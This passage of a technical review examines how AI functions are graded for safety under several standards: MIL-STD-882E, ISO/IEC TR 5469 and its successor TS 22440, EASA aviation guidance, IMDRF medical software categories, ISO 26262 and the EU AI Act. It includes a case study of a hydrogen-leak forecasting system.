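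The individual services have started to fill the gap. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, reported that the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity was investigating policy specific to machine-learning functions. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, describes a broader effort at the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, whose safety office has begun to adapt its software regulation for AI, including the criteria for control authority and level of rigour.

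Mutuel identifies several concerns that the standard's tasks do not mention, including whether the training data cover the situations that matter for safety, whether the models used for training and testing are independent, and what limits to place on pruning, which removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller. The office recommends STPA as a supplement, though Mutuel does not consider such analyses a complete solution.

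A revised standard, MIL-STD-882F, could bring these efforts together, and Mutuel lists AI and machine learning among its planned topics, but progress has been slow. The Department of Defense issued Change 1 to the existing standard in September 2023 to address civilian harm. A year later, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. The department was still considering whether to revise the standard, cancel it in favour of a civilian one, or replace parts of it.

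MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 appears to be the current version as of October 2026. Arnold Engineering Development Complex's rules of May 2026 refer to it, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), listed it as the most current version in June.

### Does more rigour make software safer?

The method replaces an indefensible estimate with questions engineers can investigate, such as whether a stop mechanism shares a power supply with the steering computer. But it rests on the assumption that more analysis and testing produce safer software. The Department of Defense claims that completed tasks increase confidence and reduce the number of contributors to hazards. That is plausible for conventional programs, where reviewers find mistakes. But the standard attaches no failure rate to any index, and two teams can complete every SwCI 1 task and deliver software of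 very different quality.

The tasks are less useful for learned software. SwCI 1, the most demanding index, adds only code analysis to the tasks for SwCI 2. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, while its behaviour depends on millions of learned values. A reviewer can read every line and still not know whether the vehicle will steer around a soldier lying in tall grass. SwCI 1 may therefore add very little assurance about the learned part, although reviewers can still find ordinary mistakes in the surrounding program.

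In-depth testing remains useful, but the task list does not specify how many situations to test or how to choose them. Devoid and Middendorf conclude in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* that learned components need a specialised safety process. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the military standard more generally, not just for AI, for defining few specific measures for each level of risk, and proposes borrowing from the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262.

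Defenders of the method can reply that developing software with appropriate rigour is only one of the two objectives JS-SSA gives software safety engineering. The other is to define requirements that target the particular software causes of each hazard. For the supply vehicle, such a requirement might be to cut drive power whenever the vehicle leaves a marked corridor. Engineers then trace the requirement to the design, the hazard and the implementation, and test it, which gives them evidence beyond a completed checklist.

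This answers much of the objection for conventional software. It also helps with a learned steering function if engineers can place the requirement outside the network, as with the corridor check. It helps less when the network itself has to recognise the soldier, because engineers cannot trace that requirement to any identifiable part of the network.

JS-SSA also permits tailoring, so a programme can replace the code analysis in the 2012 task list with tasks suited to learned software, such as checks on training data, if the acquirer and the developer both approve. Until the revised guidance exists, each programme has to decide which substitutes are good enough, and the developer, who must approve them, also has to pay for the work.

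## Grading the role by its relation to the safety function: ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, grades AI by its relation to a safety function, which MIL-STD-882E does not do. It therefore distinguishes a learned steering program from a learned emergency stop. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

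TR 5469 addresses a gap in the older standards, which mostly do not cover AI and sometimes forbid it. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) cites tables in the software part of IEC 61508 that do not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, partly because AI can make software harder to understand, predict and test. This warning does not help an engineer who has a good reason to use a neural network anyway.

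TR 5469 is not mandatory. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that a technical report contains only guidance, though courts may still treat it as a sign of what the profession considers good practice. TR 5469 presents its grading scheme as one example. The report covers AI inside safety functions, AI used to develop them, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, but it has no method for using AI to make a design inherently safe.

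### The six usage levels

The usage level depends first on whether the AI runs inside the safety-related system, is used only in developing it, or stays outside the safety function. In the first two cases, it also depends on whether the function can make decisions automatically. The definitions in the table below come from TR 5469. The examples are illustrative and concern a chemical reactor whose safety system closes the feed valve when the pressure gets too high.

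| Level | Relation to the safety function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | AI runs inside the safety-related system, and automated decisions are possible | A neural network recognises a runaway reaction and closes the valve |
| A2 | AI runs inside the safety-related system, but automated decisions are not possible | A network looks for signs that the valve is sticking and reports them to a technician |
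| B1 | AI only helps to develop a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the program that closes the valve |
| B2 | AI only helps to develop a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool writes the program that displays valve faults |
| C | AI is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network controls the feed in normal operation, and its mistakes can raise the pressure |
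| D | AI is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A network on a separate computer estimates monthly energy use from copied data |

The network that checks the valve has no authority to move it, but safety may still rely heavily on its checks. If nobody tests the valve more than once a year and the network misses a sign of sticking, the reactor can go unprotected for months. A note in TR 5469 allows for this by letting the evaluation depend on whether a diagnostic is critical to safety or one minor contribution among many.

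For development tools, the split between B1 and B2 depends on the finished function, not on how much the tool influences it. A tool that writes the shutdown program and a tool that suggests extra tests for it are both at B1. An error by the first can go straight into the program, while an error by the second leaves a gap in testing that engineers may fill in other ways. A team using AI tools will need a finer distinction than the levels provide.

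The level also depends on the rest of the design. The network that controls the feed is at level C only while a separate function protects the reactor. If the owner removes that function and relies on the network to keep the pressure safe, the network moves to A1 because it now performs the safety function. The control categories in MIL-STD-882E similarly depend on independent safeguards.

Level D requires the strongest evidence of separation. TR 5469 gives as examples a sandbox, which confines a program to certain resources, and a hypervisor, which keeps several systems apart on one computer. Both stop the AI from corrupting the safety function's memory or taking its processor time, but a feed controller in a perfect sandbox can still overfill the reactor, because neither measure stops effects that travel through the physical process.

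### Technology classes

The second part of the grade is the technology class, which depends on whether engineers have adequate methods for developing and checking the AI:

- Class I: existing functional safety standards are sufficient.
- Class II: existing standards are not fully sufficient, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards are not sufficient, and no known additional methods close the gap.

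A program that learns two constants in a well-understood equation for the reactor's cooling might belong to class I. Its behaviour follows from known physics, so reviewers can compare it with a specification. A deep network that classifies camera images is not based on such an equation, and under TR 5469, deep learning models are expected to be in class II or III.

One component can contain elements of different classes. The C++ libraries that carry out a network's calculations can be class I, because reviewers can inspect them like other software. This limits the difficult part of the assessment to the learned model but does not make that part easier.

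A component's class can depend on its application, although TR 5469 does not spell this out. For class II, the methods have to achieve the *necessary* risk reduction, which varies with the application. Suppose the available tests can show that a detector recognises at least 95% of dangerous events. That may be enough for a function with a SIL 1 target, which has to work in more than 90% of rare demands, but not for one with a SIL 3 target, which has to work in more than 99.9%. The detector could then be class II in the first function and class III in the second. A better test could also improve its class without any change to the detector.

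### Combining the levels and classes

TR 5469 combines the two scales in a table with a row for each usage level. The rows for A1 to C have identical entries, so the version below merges them.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | When the AI may learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Apply an appropriate set of requirements | No adequate methods known at publication | Only during development |
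| D | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Same as class I | Same as class I | During development and operation |

The limit on learning keeps test results relevant, because engineers test a particular version of a model and a model that keeps learning in operation gradually moves away from that version. At level D, this drift does not affect the safety function, provided the model remains segregated from it.

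The table does not show whether A1 needs more work than A2 or C, because it does not define the "appropriate set of requirements". Engineers have to assemble that set from existing standards and from later chapters on the properties of AI, testing, architecture and development processes. For class II, TR 5469 describes a procedure that divides an AI system's realisation into three stages, selects desirable properties for each, and derives acceptance criteria from them. This is a reasonable way to organise the work, but it does not provide a list of tasks comparable to the level-of-rigour tasks in MIL-STD-882E.

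In the table, only the boundary between usage levels C and D is sharp. At level D, a developer does not have to show that the AI belongs to class I or II, does not need AI-specific methods, and can let the model learn in service. Because these allowances give developers a good reason to claim level D, assessors have good reason to examine that claim closely.

### A forecast of hydrogen leaks

In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) make such a claim for a proposed system on hydrogen-fuelled ships. During bunkering, the transfer of fuel from shore to ship, compressed hydrogen can leak into the enclosed space around the tank connections, where it can ignite at concentrations from 4% to 75% in air. In their design, an emergency shutdown automatically closes the valves and stops the pumps when sensors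 detect hydrogen at 4%.

A shutdown is costly and disruptive, so operators would prefer to deal with a leak before a shutdown is needed. Ordinary sensors show only the current gas concentration, and a detailed simulation takes hours. The proposed system makes its forecast within seconds, using two models. The first is a group of seven small neural networks that estimate the leak rate from the ten seconds of readings after the leak begins, and the system averages their estimates. The second, a statistical model called a Gaussian process, then forecasts the concentration throughout the space, including places without sensors, and gives a range of uncertainty for each prediction.

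If the forecast approaches 4%, the display recommends measures such as slower fuelling or more ventilation, and the operators decide whether to take them. The emergency shutdown uses conventional logic and does not depend on the forecast.

Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested the models on 22 experiments and 10 simulations of leaks in a 5.8 m channel. The table gives the average error on test data.

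| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Leak rate | 0.052 g/s |
| Hydrogen concentration, given the true leak rate | 1.76 percentage points |
| Hydrogen concentration, given the estimated leak rate | 2.49 percentage points |

The last row is the most relevant to a real leak, because operators would not know the true rate. Flehmig and colleagues compare the 1.76-point error with the sensors' accuracy of about one percentage point, and consider the forecast close to the limit of what the measurements allow. The comparison with the 4% concentration at which the gas becomes flammable is less favourable, because an error of 2.49 points is more than 60% of that threshold.

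The uncertainty ranges have a similar problem. The second model's 95% ranges were cautious, containing 99.0% of the measured concentrations, but they averaged 12.8 percentage points wide. A range of that width centred on 7% would run from 0.6% to 13.4%, and an operator could not tell from it whether the gas could ignite. The test readings averaged 10% hydrogen, well above the 4% threshold, so the forecasts may be more precise near the threshold. Separate results for that region would be more useful to an operator than the overall average.

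Large leaks cause the most worrying errors. The data contained few leaks above 0.8 g/s, and the first model severely underestimated those above 1.0 g/s. The second model relies on that estimate, so it also predicts too little hydrogen. As Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge, the system would underestimate the hazard when the leak is most severe.

### Level C or level D?

The argument for level D is that the automatic shutdown is separate from the AI. The AI cannot operate anything, and the shutdown's logic and valves work the same way whether the AI's forecast is right, wrong or switched off. Flehmig and colleagues specify that the shutdown must meet its required SIL without the AI. They conclude that the AI has no impact on the safety function, though they describe this as their interpretation of TR 5469.

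However, TR 5469's one example of level C is an AI technique "that increases or decreases the demand rate placed on a safety system". The hydrogen forecast is meant to lower that rate. If it works, operators slow the fuelling or ventilate the space in time, and the shutdown has to act less often. If it underestimates a large leak, operators may wait until the shutdown has to act. Some of them might have responded sooner with only the sensor readings, in which case the forecast would have added a demand.

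On this reading, the system belongs at level C. Because the shutdown is independent, it can still respond to each demand, but the number of demands may change. The system could be placed at level D if only the shutdown's ability to respond counted as an "impact". That rule would be workable, but it would leave the example for level C without a purpose.

The number of demands matters because engineers may use it to set the shutdown's SIL. Suppose leaks would reach 4% once a year without the forecast, and a port expects the forecast to reduce this to once in ten years. If the port tolerates the shutdown failing to stop a dangerous leak once in 2,000 years, it can choose SIL 2 for the shutdown instead of SIL 3. If the forecast doesn't help, such failures can be expected as often as once in 200 years.

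In that case even level C would be too lenient. According to a note to the definition, level C includes AI that provides additional risk reduction and "whose failure is not critical to the level of acceptable risk". Once the port has used the forecast to justify a weaker shutdown, a failure of the forecast is critical, and the port should assess the forecast and the operators' response as part of the protection. It is safer to assume that every leak reaches the threshold and choose the shutdown's SIL accordingly. The forecast can then save money and prevent disruption without the port depending on it for safety.

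Moving the system from level D to level C would have a modest effect on the models in the study. They learned from recorded data before the tests, so they already meet the restriction on learning. The developers could no longer let the models learn during operation, an option that Flehmig and colleagues mention as an advantage of level D. They would also have to show that the models belong to class II, using evidence such as the uncertainty ranges and the proposed checks on inputs and internal behaviour. These checks still need a concrete implementation.

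The sensors need attention at either level. They belong to the shutdown system, which sends copies of their readings to the AI. To support a claim of segregation, the developers would have to show that a fault in the AI's computer cannot travel back along that connection, perhaps by using a one-way link. Even with a perfect one-way link, the shared sensors would remain a common cause of failure. If several sensors read too low, the shutdown may act late while the forecast shows operators little cause for concern. The proposed input check looks for missing values, wrong formats and flat signals, so it could easily accept a reading that changes normally but is too low.

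Flehmig and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and do not claim that it is ready for use on ships. Their tests measured how well the models predict concentrations, not what operators do with the predictions. A trial with operators would be needed to show how the forecast changes the number of demands, and therefore how much it affects the safety function.

### Do the levels reflect the actual risk?

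In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, Steimers and Bömer, of a German institute for occupational safety, criticised a draft of TR 5469, which they then expected to be published in mid-2022. They objected that its usage levels consider the AI's influence on a safety function but not the risk from the whole system and its application.

The published levels also don't reflect the severity of the harm. A network that stops a conveyor before it bruises someone's finger and a network that shuts down a chemical plant before an explosion are both at A1. They would fall into different severity categories under MIL-STD-882E and would probably have different SILs under IEC 61508.

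TR 5469 does consider risk elsewhere. The "appropriate set of requirements" starts from the risk reduction concepts of existing standards, including risk assessment and SILs, and class II depends on the necessary risk reduction. An engineer who follows the whole document therefore has to consider how much harm the application could cause. The criticism still matters when people use the level alone, as they tend to do with a short label. A safety document that calls a system "A1" without giving the SIL leaves out much of what a reader needs to know.

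Steimers and Bömer also objected to the technology classes. The draft sorted AI by whether it could comply with functional safety standards, but TR 5469 was being written because those standards did not adequately address AI. The classification also did not consider the features of each technology. Steimers and Bömer suggested using the draft's chapter on the properties of AI systems instead, because it covers problems such as the difficulty of fully evaluating a deep network.

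The published text only partly answers this. A note describes the factors in that chapter as highly relevant to the classification. They include the degree of automation, transparency, the complexity of the environment, security, hardware and the maturity of the technology. But the note appears with the usage levels, and the text gives no rule for converting any of the factors into a class. Two assessors could agree that a network is opaque and works in a complex environment but still disagree about whether it belongs to class II or III.

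Classes based on available methods are useful because a developer needs to know whether there is an accepted way to show that a system is safe enough, and a list of the system's properties does not settle that. However, the classes record whether such a way exists without giving much help in determining it. For a deep network at level A1, the choice between class II and class III decides whether the project can go ahead, and that choice rests largely on the assessor's judgement.

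### Systems that learn while they control

Ladkin raises a different objection, to how TR 5469 describes the inside of an AI system. In that description, AI often combines a model, which represents knowledge, with an algorithm, which applies the model to inputs to produce a result such as a prediction. The algorithm is expected to contain little knowledge of the application's goals, so engineers can often check it with the existing principles of IEC 61508, much as they would check a software library.

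Ladkin tests this description on adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its behaviour to changes in the machine or its surroundings. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its control system. One aim was to let the pilot keep flying with normal commands after the aircraft lost the use of some control surfaces, for example through battle damage.

In Ladkin's diagram of such an aircraft, the model represents the state of the aircraft and the air around it. An adaptive controller containing a neural network takes the place of the algorithm. It pursues the application's goals and sends commands to the actuators, so its mistakes can directly cause an accident. It is unlike a software library, and IEC 61508 does not provide an adequate way to check it. Ladkin concludes that the architecture in TR 5469 does not fit adaptive control and that its publication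 leaves the safety of adaptive controllers inadequately addressed.

One difference Ladkin identifies is less convincing. He contrasts the controller's commands with the algorithm's predictions, but acknowledges that TR 5469 gives prediction only as an example of a result.

A defender could also draw the boundary between model and algorithm elsewhere, calling the trained network the model, as machine-learning engineers usually do, and the routine that calculates its output the algorithm. The published definition of "AI model" is broad enough to allow this, since it covers any physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, process or data. This reply works fairly well for a network that no longer changes. Ladkin's complaint about terminology still applies in part, because the published list of terms defines "AI model" but not "algorithm".

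The reply does not work for a controller that keeps learning in flight. The learning procedure then changes the model while people depend on it, so the procedure affects safety far more than an ordinary library does. The usage levels do not accommodate such a controller either. An adaptive flight controller that makes automated decisions in a safety-relevant system would be at A1, where TR 5469 allows learning only during development. TR 5469 therefore gives the controller a usage level but does not permit it to operate at that level. This supports Ladkin's conclusion, although the restriction is sensible when nobody knows how to test a controller's future versions in advance.

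### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow TR 5469. The specification began as a single document and now has three parts. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, lists Part 1 as requirements and Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 gives examples. Engineers would use the requirements together with IEC 61508 or the equivalent functional safety standard for their industry.

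The third part was at the committee-draft stage in spring 2026. Voting and comments on it closed on 11 April, according to the catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* from ISS, the Serbian standards institute. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, according to BSI, the British standards body.

*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) gives some indication of the group's direction shortly before a meeting in Sydney. Some people would prefer light regulation for AI that provides less risk reduction than SIL 1. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs and is involved in the work, argues that developers of such AI should still manage their requirements and software versions and prove that the concept is valid. If the final text reflects this view, AI with a small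 safety role will still need a disciplined development process.

The new documents may also treat development tools better. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a presentation from a project on the use of Linux in safety applications, mentions that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The appendix could distinguish a tool that writes safety software from one that only suggests tests for it, a distinction that levels B1 and B2 do not make.

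The published descriptions of the three parts cover the same uses of AI as TR 5469: inside safety functions, in equipment that conventional safety functions protect people from, and in development. They list no changes to the six usage levels, but the levels could still change before publication, so a safety document that cites a level should also identify the 2024 edition.

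## Applying the rules for aircraft, medical devices, road vehicles and EU law

A usage level in TR 5469 describes how AI relates to a safety function, but not how badly a mistake could hurt someone. The rules for aircraft, medical software and road vehicles each combine severity with a different description of the AI's role. Aviation regulators consider how much authority the AI has, medical regulators consider what a clinician does with its output, and vehicle engineers consider whether a driver could still prevent the accident. The EU's AI Act, which applies across industries, is coarser because it has no severity grades for AI in products. Many of its duties depend on whether a component counts as a "safety component".

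### Aircraft: how much authority the AI has

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts much of the technical detail of EU aviation rules. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | Relation between the AI and the person | Example |
|---|---|---|
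| 0. Information automation | AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | A program sorts old maintenance records |
| 1. Assistance | AI helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | A program suggests a cruising altitude |
| 2. Human-AI teaming | AI decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | A program changes altitude while the pilot watches |
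| 3. Advanced automation | AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A cargo drone flies its route unattended |

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists two sublevels for each of Levels 1 to 3 in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. At Level 1A the AI gives a person general assistance, and at 1B it helps with decisions. Level 2A is cooperation and 2B is collaboration, in which the person and the AI share a task more closely. At Level 3A a person can override the AI, but at 3B nobody can.

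These levels do not measure danger. A program that warns pilots they are about to run off the runway is at Level 1 because the pilots do the braking, but a missed warning could contribute to a crash. The control categories in MIL-STD-882E reflect how little time the pilots have to react, but EASA's level does not, so the safety assessment has to account for it.

Aviation engineers already have a scale for that assessment, the development assurance level, which depends on the worst effect a failure could have. The levels run from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety).

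In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA uses both scales to decide which objectives an applicant must meet, such as demonstrating that the training data represent the conditions in which the system will fly. The AI level mainly affects which objectives are relevant. At Level 2, for example, the applicant has to show how the person and the AI divide the work and recover from errors, which hardly arises for a program that only highlights objects on a screen. The assurance level affects how strictly the objectives apply, and at higher assurance levels someone independent of the developers has to check more of the work.

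### One neural network that suggests a cruising altitude

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe an early application in the United States. Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The company chose this function because of its low safety criticality. The pilot always decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function has assurance level D.

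Collins gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its training process. The two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects like this one, while EASA has started with general guidance.

EASA would probably place the function at Level 1B, since it supports a decision. If an airline later connected the same network to the autopilot, so that the aircraft changed altitude by itself while the pilot watched, the function would move to Level 2. Its assurance level might also rise, because a wrong altitude could bring the aircraft close to another, although air traffic control and the collision-avoidance system would still offer some protection.

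Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under EASA's concept papers, the agency would initially accept machine learning only in items below level B, and only if developers had trained it offline on labelled examples. A rise to level B would therefore stop the project. The developers also could not claim a lower assurance level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

EASA applies a similar principle to tools. If someone fully and independently checks a tool's output, the tool may need no qualification. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a standard that matches the risk. This principle separates cases that TR 5469 groups together at level B1, because it depends on whether someone checks the output before anyone relies on it.

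### The 2025 proposal and what followed

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains draft detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. The notice responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers Levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised learning, with other techniques to follow.

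The accounts that EASA and the training company CAE gave to Halldale describe the main requirements. An applicant would have to:

- assess ordinary failures and hazards specific to AI before asking for authorisation
- define the conditions in which the system will operate, and show that the training, validation and test data represent them
- keep those datasets independent of one another and trace where the data came from
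- design the system so that its users understand its limits and can intervene safely
- set measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations in service and keep records

EASA says the proposal classifies systems by their level of authority and adjusts the assurance requirements according to their effect on safety. It also initially limits how critical an AI system may be, and rules out learning during operation in certified environments. Developers can still improve a model, but they must retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. TR 5469 also rules out learning during operation for every usage level except D.

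The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to any framework that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It wants people to remain the only decision-makers, which would leave little room for Level 2. It also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. These two demands are hard to reconcile because conventional software on many airliners already limits what a pilot's command can do, for example to prevent a stall. A consistent objection to Level 2 therefore has to be based on something particular to learned software, such as the difficulty of explaining its outputs, which the association also raises.

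AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation was due to last three months, with a second notice to follow in 2026. The second notice is to connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a third issue of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules or knowledge) and Level 3, including operations in which the responsible person is remote or absent.

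In September 2026, EASA's list of recent work included the 2025 notice and the new concept paper but no second notice. Applicants therefore still depend largely on guidance and on conditions that EASA sets for individual projects. Mitchell reports that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or Level 3B systems before 2050. The first approvals are likely to be for more modest functions. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* names runway overrun alerts and then traffic detection as candidates.

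### Medical software: what a clinician does with the output

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a framework for software as a medical device. The term covers software that has a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, such as a program that analyses brain scans. It excludes software that drives an infusion pump, which regulators assess as part of the pump.

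The framework describes the role by how significant the software's information is to a decision about the patient:

- Software *informs* clinical management if it offers options or collects relevant information, without triggering immediate or near-term action.
- Software *drives* clinical management if clinicians use its output to guide the next test or treatment, for instance to decide which patient to see first.
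- Software *treats or diagnoses* if someone or something will act on its output immediately or in the near term, whether by giving a treatment or by relying on a diagnosis.

It combines this with the patient's situation. A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration. It is serious if accurate diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid unnecessary interventions, or if timely action is important to prevent irreversible harm. In a non-serious situation, accuracy still matters but is not critical to preventing such harm. Category IV in the table has the greatest potential impact on patients.

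| Patient's situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A stroke is critical because a doctor has to find out quickly whether a blood clot or bleeding caused it. Drugs that dissolve a clot can save brain tissue, but they can kill a patient who is bleeding. If a program distinguishes between the two causes and the doctor chooses the drug based on its result, the program is in category IV. If it only moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's queue, it drives clinical management and is in category III. If it displays the treatment guideline next to the scan, it is in category II.

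An error in the queue is less dangerous than a wrong diagnosis because a radiologist will still read the scan, though perhaps too late for the drug to help. The category falls by only one step because of that possible delay.

The framework gives diagnosis the same grade as treatment, although a diagnostic program does not physically act on the patient. This is sensible if the doctor has no practical way to check the diagnosis before acting. A scale based only on physical control, such as the first few software control categories if they are read too literally, could easily miss this case. Like MIL-STD-882E, the framework does not account for how likely the program is to be wrong.

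The category depends on the manufacturer's statement of what the software is for, and software intended for several situations takes the highest category that applies. If a manufacturer describes a program as merely informative but hospitals treat its output as a diagnosis, the description misstates the program's role, even if it accurately reflects what the manufacturer intended. Judging how carefully clinicians check such advice requires evidence about human oversight, which the matrix does not provide.

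Each country decides how to use IMDRF's categories, which are not legal classes. EU guidance places category IV in Class III (the highest class for medical devices), category III in Class IIb, and categories II and I in Class IIa. A program that informs the treatment of a mild condition is therefore in the same class as one that informs the treatment of a stroke. Rule 11 of the EU's medical device regulation, which is legally binding, puts software in Class I only if it neither supports diagnostic or treatment decisions nor monitors the body.

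In January 2025 the forum published further guidance on how to describe medical device software and its specific risks. The guidance also covers software inside hardware devices, and it focuses on describing the software more fully, including its intended use, its users and its place in the patient's care, rather than on assigning a category. A fuller description partly solves the problem with a short label like "drives clinical management", which can apply to two triage programs that differ greatly in how soon a person looks at the cases they rank low.

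### Road vehicles: whether a driver can prevent the accident

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the most demanding. The rating below A, QM (quality management), requires no specific safety measures beyond a normal quality process.

Engineers find the level by rating each hazardous event, a malfunction in a particular driving situation, on three scales:

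- Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E1, a very unlikely driving situation, to E4, a common one.
- Controllability runs from C1, where nearly all drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where it is difficult or impossible to avoid.

Events that injure nobody (graded S0) or are controllable in general (C0) need no ASIL. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full table for the remaining combinations.

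| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Adding the three numbers reproduces the whole table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. One step on any scale therefore has the same effect as one step on another, so an engineer who is slightly too optimistic about drivers lowers the requirement as much as one who underestimates the injuries.

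Controllability is the factor that depends on the system's role. Suppose a lane-keeping function wrongly steers a car towards the next lane on a busy motorway, and the hazard is rated S3 for severity and E4 for exposure. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Who can correct the steering | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|
| A driver who is holding the wheel and can easily overpower the steering motor | C1 | B |
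| A driver who is watching the road with both hands off the wheel | C2 | C |
| Nobody, because the car has no driver | C3 | D |

Removing the driver's ability to intervene raises the requirement by two levels, so Abbaspour and colleagues expect more automation to push some systems to higher levels. For random hardware failures, the single step from level C to level D lowers the permitted rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per hour.

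Removing the driver does not always raise the rating. A minor injury in a rare situation (S1 and E2) stays at QM with or without a driver. Other road users can also affect controllability, for instance when they can easily brake behind a driverless car that stops without reason at low speed. Engineers have to rate each event separately, because a driver who cannot correct a sudden swerve may cope well with a gradual loss of power.

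Engineers assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) to each hazard without counting safety mechanisms within the system. A second steering computer therefore does not lower the ASIL of the steering hazard, although under certain conditions engineers may divide the safety requirement between two independent channels.

### Components below any ASIL

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue that it is a mistake, especially for AI, to read a QM rating as a finding that a component does not matter for safety. An ASIL concerns malfunctions, while insufficiencies fall under ISO 21448, the full standard that followed ISO/PAS 21448.

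Their example is a driver-assistance feature that lets people take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The car's perception software checks lane markings and road geometry, and the feature becomes available only if both are good enough. If the software accepts an unsuitable road, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car needs manual steering.

Abbaspour and colleagues rated unintended activation of the feature as QM under ISO 26262, meaning it received no ASIL, because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, they found a hazard with severity S2 and controllability C2. That standard calls for a closer look at the remaining risk whenever an event could injure someone and is not generally controllable, even if it has no ASIL. They propose that the car use different kinds of sensing to confirm that it is on a suitable road.

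The general argument is sound. In the table, an event with S1 and C1 is always QM, however often it occurs, so a perception error that causes light injuries every day would never receive an ASIL. The case study is weaker. An event with S2 and C2 is QM only if the exposure is E1 or E2, and at E3 it is ASIL A. The driver's legal responsibility is not a factor in the table, so the QM rating needs evidence that the situation is rare. Abbaspour and colleagues also assume, for the sake of discussion, that the remaining risk is too high, so they show how a QM component could contribute to an unacceptable hazard without showing that this one does.

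The allocation should record what the QM rating covers. An entry such as "QM for malfunctions of the activation logic" shows that the question of an inadequate network is still open, whereas a later team that reads "not safety-relevant" may leave the network out of every further analysis.

### The AI Act: safety components and high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies AI in products through Article 6(1). An AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

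1. It is a safety component of a product under one of the laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product.
2. The product has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, an examination by an independent body, under that law.

The Act requires the developer of any high-risk system to manage risks, control the quality of training data, document the system, enable logging and human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Solutions must be proportionate, but the Act has no equivalent of an ASIL to distinguish high-risk systems that could cause minor injuries from those that could kill many people.

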